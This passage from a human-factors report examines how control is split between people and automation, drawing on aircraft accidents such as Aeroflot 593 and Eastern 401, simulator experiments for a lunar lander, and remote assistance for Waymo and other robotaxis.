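The bank then increased at 1 degree per second or less, too slowly for anyone to feel. Eldar noticed first and asked why the aircraft was turning. The pilots guessed that it had entered a holding pattern, a circuit that aircraft fly while waiting. They were trying to explain why the autopilot would turn the aircraft, but the autopilot could no longer control the turn.

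The retained automation made the situation worse. A banked aircraft needs more lift to hold its altitude, just as a tilted lunar lander needs more thrust. The lift has to be 1.41 times the weight at 45 degrees of bank and 1.56 times at 50. The altitude hold kept raising the nose to produce the extra lift. At just over 50 degrees, the recorder showed lift of 1.6 times the weight, and the wings began to stall. By then the autopilot could no longer maintain the altitude, but the altitude hold was still active.

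The co-pilot began to correct the roll when the bank was 63 degrees. He did not disconnect the autopilot or push the column forward, and the bank kept increasing to 90 degrees. An "autopilot off" warning sounded only when forces on the column also disconnected the altitude hold, 42 seconds after the roll control had disconnected. The aircraft crashed less than two minutes later, killing all 75 people on board.

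### Eastern 401: a light that went out

On 29 December 1972 a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the lamp that shows the nose wheel is down did not light. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and switched on the autopilot. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), the captain and first officer then tried to free the lamp's jammed cover while the flight engineer went below to look at the wheel.

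About 288 seconds before the crash, the aircraft dipped slightly. The captain may have leaned on the control column as he turned to tell the engineer to go below. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilot computers was in use, was enough to cancel the altitude hold. The autopilot then no longer controlled the altitude, but it kept the aircraft's attitude steady unless a light push on the column changed it.

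A push in pitch cancelled the altitude hold but did not move the lever that engaged the autopilot, although a push in roll would have moved it to a lower setting. The only signs of the change were that a light on the control panel went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays.

The part of the autopilot that still worked may have strengthened the crew's false belief. Soon after the dip, the first officer set a new heading, and the autopilot turned the aircraft correctly and held that heading during the descent.

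The main descent began 160 seconds before the crash, when one or both pilots reduced the thrust. The NTSB concluded that they probably did so deliberately because the aircraft was flying slightly too fast. With the altitude hold on, that would have been a normal correction.

When the aircraft was 250 feet too low, a chime sounded for half a second, but nobody reacted. An amber light should also have flashed, but Eastern had disabled it below 2,500 feet, according to FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*. Seconds before impact, the first officer asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?" The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two more died later. The nose wheel had been down all along, but both bulbs in the lamp had burned out.

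The two autopilot computers may also have given the pilots conflicting information. A push of 15 to 20 pounds could have cancelled the altitude hold in one computer and left "ALT" on the first officer's display. The NTSB decided that this was not a critical factor because the first officer had probably engaged the computer that needed a 20-pound push to cancel the hold, in which case both displays would have changed. But the NTSB inferred this from what pilots usually did and could not establish which computer was on.

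Investigators blamed the crew for failing to monitor the instruments. The altimeters were correct throughout, and one pilot should have been watching them. But someone looking elsewhere can easily miss a light going out. The FAA later concluded that an accidental change of autopilot mode should be "compelling and unmistakable".

### Showing the state of each part

A display can prevent some of this confusion by listing what needs controlling and who is controlling it. The 777 showed the mode of the autothrottle, and the pilots had to work out what that meant for the speed. At 500 feet, a display organised by quantity might have shown:

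| Quantity | Controlled by | Target | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Pilot | 3-degree descent | Slightly high, sinking too fast |
| Direction | Pilot | Runway centre line | On target |
| Speed | Pilot, with thrust at idle | 137 knots | 137 knots, falling |

The word "Pilot" in the last row would have contradicted the pilot's belief. The trend would also have shown that the speed was on target only for a moment. This layout is a sketch, and only tests with pilots could show whether they would read it in time.

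The display also has to show the actual state of the machine. The A310's display showed the mode the pilots had selected, even after the autopilot had lost its connection to the ailerons. A sensor on that connection could have reported the loss. A car could likewise check whether the steering motor is applying force, instead of whether the driver has switched on lane centring.

A correct mode display is not enough. Lacagnina cites the NTSB's finding that pilots often miss changes on it, especially ones they do not expect. Asiana's rules required pilots to call out their selections, but the pilot selected flight level change without calling it out, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time. A busy crew needs a signal that does not depend on someone looking at the display or remembering to speak.

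### Signalling changes

The times in the Aeroflot report suggest that a warning could have given the co-pilot enough time to stop the roll. The autopilot had lost roll control by 17:55:29. The bank was 20 degrees at 17:55:36 and 45 degrees at 17:55:49, so it probably passed 40 degrees at about 17:55:46. A warning when the autopilot lost roll control would have come about 17 seconds before that. The investigators estimated that a person needs 10 to 11 seconds to take in the situation after a long distraction, and that the co-pilot could have stopped the roll if he had begun to react by 40 degrees.

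They also wanted an alarm for excessive bank. If it had sounded at 30 degrees, the steepest bank the autopilot would use, it would have come about 12 seconds later than a warning of the disconnection and only about five seconds before the bank reached 40 degrees. On Eastern 401, the chime came at least two minutes after the altitude hold had disengaged. A signal that automation has stopped controlling something gives people more time than an alarm about the result.

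Signalling every change equally loudly would cause other problems. On Aeroflot 593, warnings about altitude and the autopilot took priority over the stall warning, which started five seconds late and sounded for only four seconds. Pilots who hear an alarm every time they press a button may also learn to ignore it.

The signal for a change of control should be more noticeable when the person didn't ask for the change. When a pilot selects a new mode, a brief change on the display is enough. When automation releases a part by itself, or as a side effect of something else, the signal should include a sound and name the part, such as "roll released". A Russian airworthiness standard cited in the Russian Ministry of Transport report made a similar distinction. For mode changes that could happen involuntarily or automatically, it required a signal noticeable enough for pilots to detect the change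 in time.

The 777's HOLD mode needs the louder signal, because the pilot moved the levers to stop a climb and did not mean to give up automatic speed control. KQED reports that Asiana asked for an audible warning of this kind, and that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

### Making release deliberate

People sometimes need to overpower automation, so designers often let force on the controls release it. Three cases show how hard it is to choose the force:

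| Aircraft | Force that released the automation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | 15 or 20 pounds | A pilot may have cancelled the altitude hold by leaning on the column |
| Aeroflot 593 | 24 to 29 pounds (11 to 13 kilograms) | Two people released the roll control without noticing |
| Japan Airlines 706 | About 50 pounds | The aircraft pitched up violently |

On the Japan Airlines flight, the captain feared that the aircraft was about to exceed its speed limit in a descent, so he pulled on the control column while the autopilot was still engaged. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft responded at once to all the force he had built up, with a jolt of 2.3 times gravity followed by further oscillations. People were injured, according to the NTSB's 1999 account.

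If pushing on the controls releases the automation, a low force threshold makes accidental release more likely, and a high one can produce a bump, as with a car's steering motor. A button on the control wheel avoids both problems because the pilot can press it before pushing. The L-1011 and the A310 both had one. Release by force should remain as an emergency backup, with a warning and a gradual change in the force.

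Designers should also measure the release force on the finished machine. The A310's manual listed 15 to 17 kilograms for the roll control, about a third more than the investigators found. The manual told pilots not to oppose the autopilot, but the investigators thought the crew may not have known that doing so could disconnect only the autopilot's roll control.

Releasing more than one part together is sometimes safer. If the A310's autopilot had released the altitude hold along with the roll control, it would not have kept raising the nose as the bank steepened. But the pilots would then have had to control the altitude as well, and without a warning they might not have known that either.

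### Protecting a critical limit in every mode

Another approach is to make the person's false belief harmless. The Asiana pilot thought the autothrottle would keep the speed from falling too low, and in most modes it would have. If a pilot switched the autothrottle off but left it armed, it would "wake up" and add thrust when the aircraft became too slow, but it would not do so if the pilot left it on in HOLD.

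The wake-up speed was 8 knots below the reference landing speed, which was 132 knots for this approach, so the autothrottle would have added thrust at about 124 knots. The low-speed alert came at 120 knots, and the instructor added thrust four seconds later. Automatic protection would have acted at least four seconds before he did, and probably earlier. That might have been enough to clear the seawall, since the speed had just begun to rise when the aircraft hit it.

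After the crash, the NTSB asked Boeing to develop and evaluate changes that would keep the aircraft's energy, a combination of speed, height and thrust, above a safe minimum throughout a flight, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB also asked the FAA to have specialists write requirements for better low-energy alerts. The 777's alert was meant to prevent a stall in cruise, where a crew usually has plenty of height. Near the ground, an alert has to come early enough for the engines to speed up and stop the descent.

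Two Airbus A320 flights give some support for this method. EASA's *Aeroplane Mode Awareness During Final Approach* (2014), a bulletin from Europe's aviation regulator, describes how both became too slow on the same approach to Tel Aviv, five days apart. At least the first was in "open descent", which sets the thrust to idle. On both flights a voice called out "speed, speed, speed". The first crew abandoned the approach, and automatic protection also commanded full thrust. The second crew added thrust themselves and continued. Both aircraft landed safely. Two flights are too few to show how reliable the warning is, but they show that crews can recover from this kind of error if they learn of it early enough.

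Protection can also cause harm if its sensors are wrong, as on Qantas Flight 72, and pilots may monitor the speed less carefully if they know the machine will catch a mistake. Neither problem justifies removing protection in only one mode, because pilots can come to rely on it in the other modes and then lose it without realising. If a designer has to leave such a gap, the display should show that the protection is off.

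### Should the autothrottle stay on when the pilot flies by hand?

Airlines and manufacturers have to decide whether a pilot who disconnects the autopilot should also take over the thrust by switching off the autothrottle. Leaving it on makes the handover partial.

Boeing designed the 777's autothrottle for use in manual flight as well as with the autopilot. The argument for keeping it on is much the same as for P66. The thrust needed changes with wind, flaps and descent angle, and a pilot who does not have to adjust it can concentrate on the flight path. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to NTSB's *Operational Factors*.

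The case against leaving the autothrottle on while the pilot flies manually is that pitch and thrust are coupled. A pilot who raises the nose loses speed, and the autothrottle responds by adding thrust. If the engines are below the wings, the extra thrust tends to raise the nose further. In 2014 EASA recommended that airlines emphasise in training the risks of final approaches where automation controls part of the aircraft's energy and the pilot controls the rest, but it did not advise pilots to switch the autothrottle off.

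Pilots also need to practise controlling thrust. The NTSB thought that with more manual flying in training, the Asiana pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. It cited FAA guidance that pilots should regularly fly by hand. Both support practising with the autothrottle off, preferably when the workload is low, but neither shows that pilots should switch it off on every manual approach.

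Aircraft types also differ, and EASA told airlines to follow the manufacturer's recommendations for each one. On the 777, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering guidance, returned the autothrottle to controlling the speed. The Asiana crew switched off each flight director, but the two were never off together. If they had been, even briefly, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots. Boeing's manuals did not mention turning both switches off and back on.

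Leaving the autothrottle on is reasonable if the pilot has checked that it is controlling the speed. If it is in HOLD or another mode that does not control speed, the pilot should either select one that does or take over the thrust. A designer could make this easier by having the autothrottle return to speed control and announce the change whenever the pilot disconnects the autopilot on approach. A pilot who did not want that could switch the autothrottle off.

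### A checklist for a display

An assessor should go through these questions for every combination of manual and automatic control that the system allows:

1. Can the person see who or what is controlling each important quantity, without having to work it out from the name of a mode?
2. Does the display distinguish automation that is controlling something from automation that is only switched on?
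3. Does the display take its information from what the actuators are doing, and do all the screens agree?
4. Can the person see the target, the actual value and which way the value is moving? If no control loop is using the target, is that obvious?
5. If automation releases a part that nobody asked it to release, does a sound name the part at once?
6. Could that sound delay or hide a more urgent warning?
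7. Does the display reveal a release caused by accidental force, even if two people are holding the controls?
8. Which critical limits does the automation still protect, and does the display show any that it does not?

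## Testing the division with people

A busy pilot may not read a display even if it meets every item on that checklist. To find out whether a division of control works, a designer has to put trained people in a simulator, give them part of the control and measure how well they perform.

| What to measure | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Distance from the planned path, touchdown speed, propellant used | The person can't control the part they were given |
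| Workload | The person's own rating, and response times on a small extra task | The person copes but has nothing left for a surprise |
| Situation awareness | Questions or spoken reports about height, fuel and who controls what | The person flies well but has lost track of something else |
| Failure detection | Faults that the testers inject, some of them in the retained automation | The person relies on a control loop that has stopped working |

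Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Each measure should cover separate periods before, during and after the switch, because an average over the whole flight can hide a short peak. If a pilot's response time doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for ten seconds of a 100-second approach, the average for the approach rises only to 0.88 seconds.

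Testers should also measure performance on tasks that never pass between the person and the automation. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes a US Navy experiment in which people tracked a moving target while sorting signals into two classes. When the target moved faster, they got better at the sorting and no worse at the tracking, apparently because they had changed how they tracked. A tester who scored only the tracking would have concluded that the target's speed made no difference.

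### The MIT and Draper landing experiment

The experiment closest to the proposed lander is the one in Hainley's thesis, which researchers at MIT and Draper Laboratory published as a journal paper two years later. Its thirteen subjects had experience with flight simulators. They flew a simulator, without motion, of Altair, a lander that NASA was then planning. Each flew 24 approaches, which all began under full automation and then switched to one of three modes:

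| Mode | What the pilot controlled | What the automation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch only | Pitch | Roll, yaw and descent rate |
| Three axes | Pitch, roll and yaw | Descent rate |
| Three axes and descent-rate switch | Pitch, roll, yaw and the target descent rate, in steps | The thrust needed to hold that rate |

The stick used rate-command attitude-hold, as Armstrong's did, and guidance needles showed the pilot which way to steer. The hardest mode was essentially P66. In half the approaches, the landing point also moved at the moment of the switch, so the pilot took over with an error to correct.

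The researchers gave the pilots two more jobs, both ranked below flying. The second priority was to choose quickly between two responses whenever a signal appeared. A pilot with attention to spare answers promptly, so a slower answer indicates a higher workload. The third priority was to call out the altitude, the fuel and the craft's location or nearby hazards. Because this job had the lowest priority, it was the most likely to suffer when the pilot ran short of attention. The pilots also rated their own workload on a version of the Bedford scale, which is based on how much spare capacity a person has.

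*Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (Hainley, Duda and colleagues, 2013) reports that workload rose and callouts became less accurate in proportion to the number of axes the pilot was flying. Responses on the secondary task slowed significantly after the mode switch, which agreed with the pilots' ratings.

Pitch errors allow a particularly fair comparison of the three modes, because the pilots flew pitch by hand in all of them. When the landing point stayed fixed, pitch errors grew steadily from the easiest mode to the hardest (*p* = 0.025), so taking on the other axes made pilots worse at controlling pitch. When the landing point moved, pitch errors were larger overall (*p* = 0.0005) but no longer grew steadily with the difficulty of the mode. Correcting for the new landing point may have been so demanding that the extra axes made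 little further difference.

The *p*-values give the chance of seeing differences at least this large if there were no real effect. They measure the strength of the evidence but don't show how many degrees of error or seconds of delay each axis adds, which a designer would need to know. The error and delay also depend on the vehicle. Altair's large inertia made it sluggish, which the researchers thought made smooth handovers particularly difficult.

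The results favour handing over only the axes the job requires. A pilot who wants to fly further along the path to clear a crater needs only pitch, and could leave roll and yaw to the computer.

### Where the pilot's attention goes

An eye tracker can show why the callouts suffer. In *Analyzing the effects of dynamic task allocation on human-automation system performance*, Johnson (2015) recorded where twelve people looked as they switched a simulated lander between automatic control and two manual modes. When they took over two axes, the share of attention they gave the attitude indicator rose by 14 per cent, and the share they gave the instruments for the secondary task and the callouts fell by 5 per cent.

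In some of Johnson's runs, the mode changed but the flying task stayed with whoever already had it. Attention to the attitude indicator still fell by up to 13 per cent, because the guidance was commanding less pitching by that stage of the descent and the instrument needed less watching. Comparing measurements before and after the switch would have made the switch look like the cause, so testers need matching runs with no switch, measured at the same heights.

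*A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance* (2017) turns these observations into something a designer can calculate. It treats losing situation awareness as becoming less certain about the state of the craft. For example, if a pilot knows the height exactly at one glance but knows the descent rate only to within half a metre per second, the height is uncertain by 2.5 metres after five seconds and by 5 metres after ten. Each new glance reduces the uncertainty. In the model, whether the pilot looks back at an instrument partly depends on how uncertain its reading has become. It also depends on how noticeable and valuable the instrument is and how much effort it takes to look.

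The model's predictions of how pilots would divide their attention among the instruments were within 3.6 per cent of the experimental data on average. The fit is close, but the data came from one small experiment in one simulator. The model is most useful for finding the instrument a pilot is likely to neglect under a proposed division of control, so that testers can ask about it.

#### Simulating the pilot as well

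Computer models can also narrow down the divisions worth testing. In *Human-Automation Task Allocation in Lunar Landing*, Wen (2011) ran 160 landings with a simulated pilot, assigning the decisions and the flying separately to either the pilot or the automation. Landings were most accurate and used the least fuel when the simulated pilot made the decisions and the automation flew.

Wen's result counts against the proposed lander, whose pilot steers. It also agrees with the NASA hover tests, in which pilots who commanded a destination generally landed closest to the target. But Wen scored only fuel and accuracy, and the simulated pilot chose among sites on a map. A real pilot may see a boulder late and want to move at once. The result is a good reason to include a mode in which the pilot only moves the landing point, and to compare it with steering.

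Wen then had eleven people choose landing points in 68 trials each. They left room for the errors they expected at touchdown and considered how likely they were to have to fly by hand. So deciding who flies can change where the pilot chooses to land, even if choosing the site was never part of the handover. People allowed for their errors more fully when they saw them plotted on a chart than when they relied on memories of earlier landings, so crews in training should see a plot of where their own landings fell.

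### Catching failures

A pilot who takes over attitude control still has to notice when something else fails. Kaderka (2014), in *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, trained fourteen experienced pilots to detect a thruster stuck on, a fuel leak and erratic guidance needles in a large-motion NASA simulator. Their detection time depended on the type of failure and the number of axes they were flying. Feeling the craft move made no difference, even for failures that moved it. Workload rose and awareness fell with each added axis, and both worsened further when the pilots also had to watch for failures.

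In a second experiment, Kaderka tracked the eyes of twelve pilots. Before reporting a failure, they looked longer at the part of the display where it showed. This suggests that pilots first notice a reading that doesn't fit, then watch it until they are sure. After taking over, the pilots looked more at the instruments they needed for flying, but they were no quicker to detect failures on those instruments. It is therefore risky to assume that pilots will catch a fault because it shows on a display they are using.

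#### How often things go wrong in the test

The number of failures that testers inject can change the result. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots fly 32 test landings each, half under full automation and half controlling pitch, roll and descent rate themselves. Five pilots had a failure in a quarter of their landings, and the other five had one in three quarters. The pilots had to identify each failure as either a stuck thruster or a noisy radar.

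A simple count of failures detected would flatter a pilot who reported one on every flight. Marquez and Ramirez therefore used a measure of sensitivity, *d*′:

*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)

*Z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who is guessing has equal rates of hits and false alarms, and so a *d*′ of zero. Applying the formula to the average rates in each condition gives:

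| | Failures in 25% of landings | Failures in 75% of landings |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 83% hits, 12% false alarms, *d*′ = 2.1 | 93% hits, 13% false alarms, *d*′ = 2.6 |
| Pilot controls pitch, roll and descent rate | 78% hits, 26% false alarms, *d*′ = 1.4 | 92% hits, 15% false alarms, *d*′ = 2.4 |

Pilots who met more failures were better at detecting them (*p* = 0.048). The difference between automatic and manual flight was not significant (*p* = 0.237), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. A pilot in the group with few failures met only about four in each mode, so a single miss changed that pilot's hit rate by about 25 percentage points. The averages are also less reliable than they look. Marquez and Ramirez give this group's overall hit rate as 87.5 per cent in their text, but the rates in their table average 80.5 per cent. Their correction to perfect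 scores may explain the gap, since a common version of it would turn four out of four into 87.5 per cent.

A real lander should fail on far fewer than a quarter of its flights, so a test with frequent failures will tend to make pilots look better than they would be in service. Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at both high and low failure rates.

Neither experiment made the automatic throttle fail while a pilot was steering. This is a larger gap for this report because a P66-style division relies on the pilot most to catch that failure.

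#### Giving a task back to keep people alert

Temporarily taking over an automated task may make people better at monitoring it afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people oversee an automated engine-monitoring task while they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, in three half-hour sessions. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes midway through the second session. Another group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. The task stayed automated throughout for the rest.

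In the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected few of the automation's failures. The two groups that were then given ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures afterwards than the people who were not. The practice may have taught them what a failure looked like, or it may have broken the monotony. The method suits long periods of supervision, such as a motorway journey or a shift in a chemical plant, better than a lunar descent that lasts only minutes.

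### Does more automation make failures worse?

The usual argument against keeping a lot of automation is that people cope badly when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend it with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had helped to write in 2014. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

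The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how consistently each result rose or fell with that rank. A score of 1 means that it rose at every step, and −1 that it fell at every step:

| Result | Average score | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |
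| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is much better established than the harm after a failure. The *p*-values for failures and awareness come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The more cautious two-tailed test doubles them to 0.062 and 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An automatic throttle selects actions, so retained automation of this kind falls in the riskier category.

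#### The control-room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief equipment, either without automation or with one of three degrees of automated help. Crews with more automation handled failures no worse, and their awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

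Wickens and colleagues make the serious objection that the automation never failed. A valve failed to close, but the system helping the crew kept working. A better assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that does not show how the crew would manage if the assistant gave the wrong instruction. They also object that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than the usual test of whether they know what the readings are. The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

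Wickens and colleagues also object that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, but small samples also limit the experiments that support their own view. They concede that their 18 studies included little work with real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning see this as a flaw in the approach itself. In an earlier reply to Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should develop principles from realistic cases rather than try to deduce performance from laboratory data.

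*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, gives the sceptics some support. In another complex control environment, people reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Their performance varied least at the highest level of automation, though a middle level gave much of the benefit.

For partial handover, the two sides mostly describe different failures. The control-room result makes it less likely that a pilot with an automatic throttle would handle a fuel leak worse. The meta-analysis is the better guide to what happens if the throttle itself fails. A lander test should include both kinds of failure, and should use trained crews in a realistic cockpit so that neither side's objections apply.

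### How much to show, and who decides when to switch

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators had four sessions on a computer test that required them to do several tasks at once. A program estimated each aviator's workload and used the estimate to decide when to offer to automate a task or return it to the aviator.

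In two sessions a "transparent" display showed the state of the automation and the reasons for its actions, and in two an "opaque" display left these out. With each display, the aviators had a choice about the handoffs in one session and no choice in the other. The table gives the effect sizes as η², roughly the share of the variation in a result that a factor accounts for.

| Result | Transparent display | Voluntary handoffs |
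|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (*p* = 0.002, η² = 0.35) | Effect depended on the display (*p* = 0.006, η² = 0.29) |
| Situation awareness | Worse understanding and prediction (*p* = 0.005, η² = 0.29) | Better understanding across handoffs (*p* < 0.001, η² = 0.58) |
| Trust | No clear effect (*p* = 0.098) | Better (*p* = 0.002, η² = 0.34) |

The largest effect was that choosing their handoffs improved aviators' understanding. Aviators who chose also spent less time needlessly checking on a task once it was automated. This supports letting the pilot start the handover when there is time. A system sometimes has to force a handover, such as when a throttle controller fails and there is no time to get the pilot's consent, so a tester should measure both chosen and forced handovers.

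The result for displays surprised the researchers, who had expected transparency to lower workload. Slides from a NASA course suggest that transparency could limit the harm when automation fails without reducing the benefits when it works, but in the Army test it took more of the aviators' attention. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on request or in selected phases of flight.

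That advice goes too far for a system that can release part of its control. The transparent display combined the state of the automation with its reasons, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two added the burden. A word such as "Pilot" beside the speed is quicker to read than an explanation. The experiment also measured workload, awareness and trust, so a display that was a burden might still have helped someone notice a control loop that had quietly stopped. On Aeroflot 593, hiding the state of the roll control was fatal. A sensible design to test would always show who controls each quantity and give the reasons only when the pilot asks.

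### A test plan for the lunar lander

The test should compare the proposed division with three alternatives:

| Condition | What the pilot controls | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Nothing | Shows how attention and workload change during a descent with no handover |
| Landing point | Where the craft will land | Tests Wen's prediction that the pilot should decide and the automation should fly |
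| Proposed division | Tilt and target descent rate | This is the design on trial |
| Full takeover | Tilt and thrust | Shows whether keeping the automatic throttle helps |

NASA rejected full manual takeover for Apollo after simulations. The landing experiments above did not test it, and the autopilot kept the craft steady in every condition. The new lander has different displays from Apollo's, so NASA's earlier conclusion may not apply to it.

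Each pilot should train on all four conditions and then fly them all, in an order that varies from pilot to pilot so that practice does not favour any one condition. In half the runs, a boulder should appear near the landing point just as the pilot takes over. In some runs the pilot should choose when to take over, and in others the computer should prompt the pilot to do so. A few runs should leave out the secondary task and the callouts, since these add to the workload they are meant to measure.

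#### Failures to inject

| Failure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Throttle sticks, and a warning sounds | Whether the pilot understands the warning and can recover |
| Throttle sticks, and the warning fails too | Whether the pilot notices that the craft is not following the target |
| Speed sensor drifts, so the computer holds the wrong descent rate | Whether the pilot notices when the display looks normal |
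| Engine reaches its limit during a steep tilt | Whether the pilot levels the craft |
| Fuel leaks while all the automation works | Whether steering distracts the pilot from other faults |
| A knock on the stick starts a handover | Whether the pilot realises who has control |

Pilots should have no hint that the test includes failures until the first one happens. That first failure is the closest the test can get to a failure in service, and it can't be repeated with the same pilot, who will then be expecting another. The testers should spread these first failures across the conditions and analyse them separately.

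#### How quickly the pilot has to act

The designer can calculate a deadline for each failure. Suppose the craft is upright and descending at 1 metre per second when the thrust sticks at 10 per cent below the craft's weight. It then accelerates downwards at 0.1 × 1.62, or 0.162 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds the pilot switches to a backup throttle and applies full thrust, 20 per cent above the weight, which slows the craft at 0.324. Braking is twice as strong as the unwanted acceleration, so it takes half as long to return to 1 metre per second. The height used up, in metres, is:

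*h* = (*t* + 0.081*t*²) + (0.5*t* + 0.0405*t*²) = 1.5*t* + 0.12*t*²

The first bracket is the fall before the pilot acts, and the second is the fall while braking. A pilot at 50 metres has about 15 seconds to notice the fault, understand it and switch, while a pilot at 20 metres has only 8.

Investigators of the Aeroflot 593 crash allowed 10 to 11 seconds for a person to take in a situation after a long distraction. By that estimate, a distracted pilot below about 30 metres would react too late. Below that height, the lander would need to switch to the backup throttle by itself, and the test should check that the pilot understands what it has done.

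#### What counts as a fail

The designer should set the limits before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The proposed division fails if:

1. Any trained pilot exceeds the craft's limits for speed or tilt at touchdown when nothing has gone wrong.
2. The pilots' typical Cooper-Harper rating is worse than 3, which is NASA's limit.
3. Any pilot gives a wrong answer when the testers pause the simulator, blank the displays and ask who or what is controlling the thrust.
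4. Any pilot misses the deadline after a warning that worked.
5. The pilots' workload is no lower than with full takeover, or they are slower to detect failures.

If a pilot misses a deadline when the warning has also failed, that alone is not enough reason to reject the design, because no pilot can watch everything. But it means the crew cannot be the only protection against those two faults occurring together.

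Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. If all 24 pilots in a test caught their first failure in time, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 12 per cent, by the same calculation as for Crew Dragon's flights. Showing that the rate was below 5 per cent would take 59 pilots with no misses, far more than the number of astronauts likely to train for the first landings. Because a test of practical size can reveal a bad division of control but can't establish that a division is safe, the design will also need backups that work when the pilot doesn't notice a failure.

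## Partial control of AI drivers and software agents

The proposed lander's autopilot and throttle controller are separate, and engineers wrote the rules each one follows. Many newer systems rely on learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. People already divide control with such models in driverless taxis, cooling plants and programs that operate a computer.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

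A robotaxi has no driver, so a person who helps it usually does so from an office. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how the company's remote assistants do this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a question.
2. An assistant looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what it has detected, and can rewind the video.
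3. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, requests a particular lane or proposes a path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and often resolves the problem before one arrives. The assistant takes over one decision, while the automation keeps steering, speed and collision avoidance. This is a shallow command, like moving the landing site in Apollo's P64, except that the car can reject it.

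A Waymo car and a remote assistant handled different tasks when the car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car braked by itself. The assistant, who was in Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

#### What seven companies told a US senator

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that remote staff can advise its driverless lorries but cannot drive them. Markey's office compared the companies' replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table shows the delay in sending information one way, in milliseconds (ms).

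| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | No figure given |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
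| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each assistant takes the next request from any car rather than watching particular cars. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty, so the assistants could not have been steering all the cars.

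The staffing figures do not measure how often assistants change what a car does, and all seven companies refused to disclose that. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, because its cars have become better at going around them.

Waymo says that the car is in control at all times. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, disagrees. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* calls the company's remote assistants drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Both descriptions are partly right, because an assistant never turns the wheel but can decide with a single answer whether the car moves. Whether assistants count as drivers affects who should be allowed to do the job. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and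 need only a local driving licence, while Markey's office thinks that they should generally hold a US one.

#### How much delay matters

Markey's office also worries about the delay. It cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 2.8 metres in 250 ms. But the assistant also has to look at the scene and respond, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In five seconds the car travels 56 metres. Moving every assistant to the United States would save only a tenth of a second each way, so the car has to handle outdated advice wherever the assistant is. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

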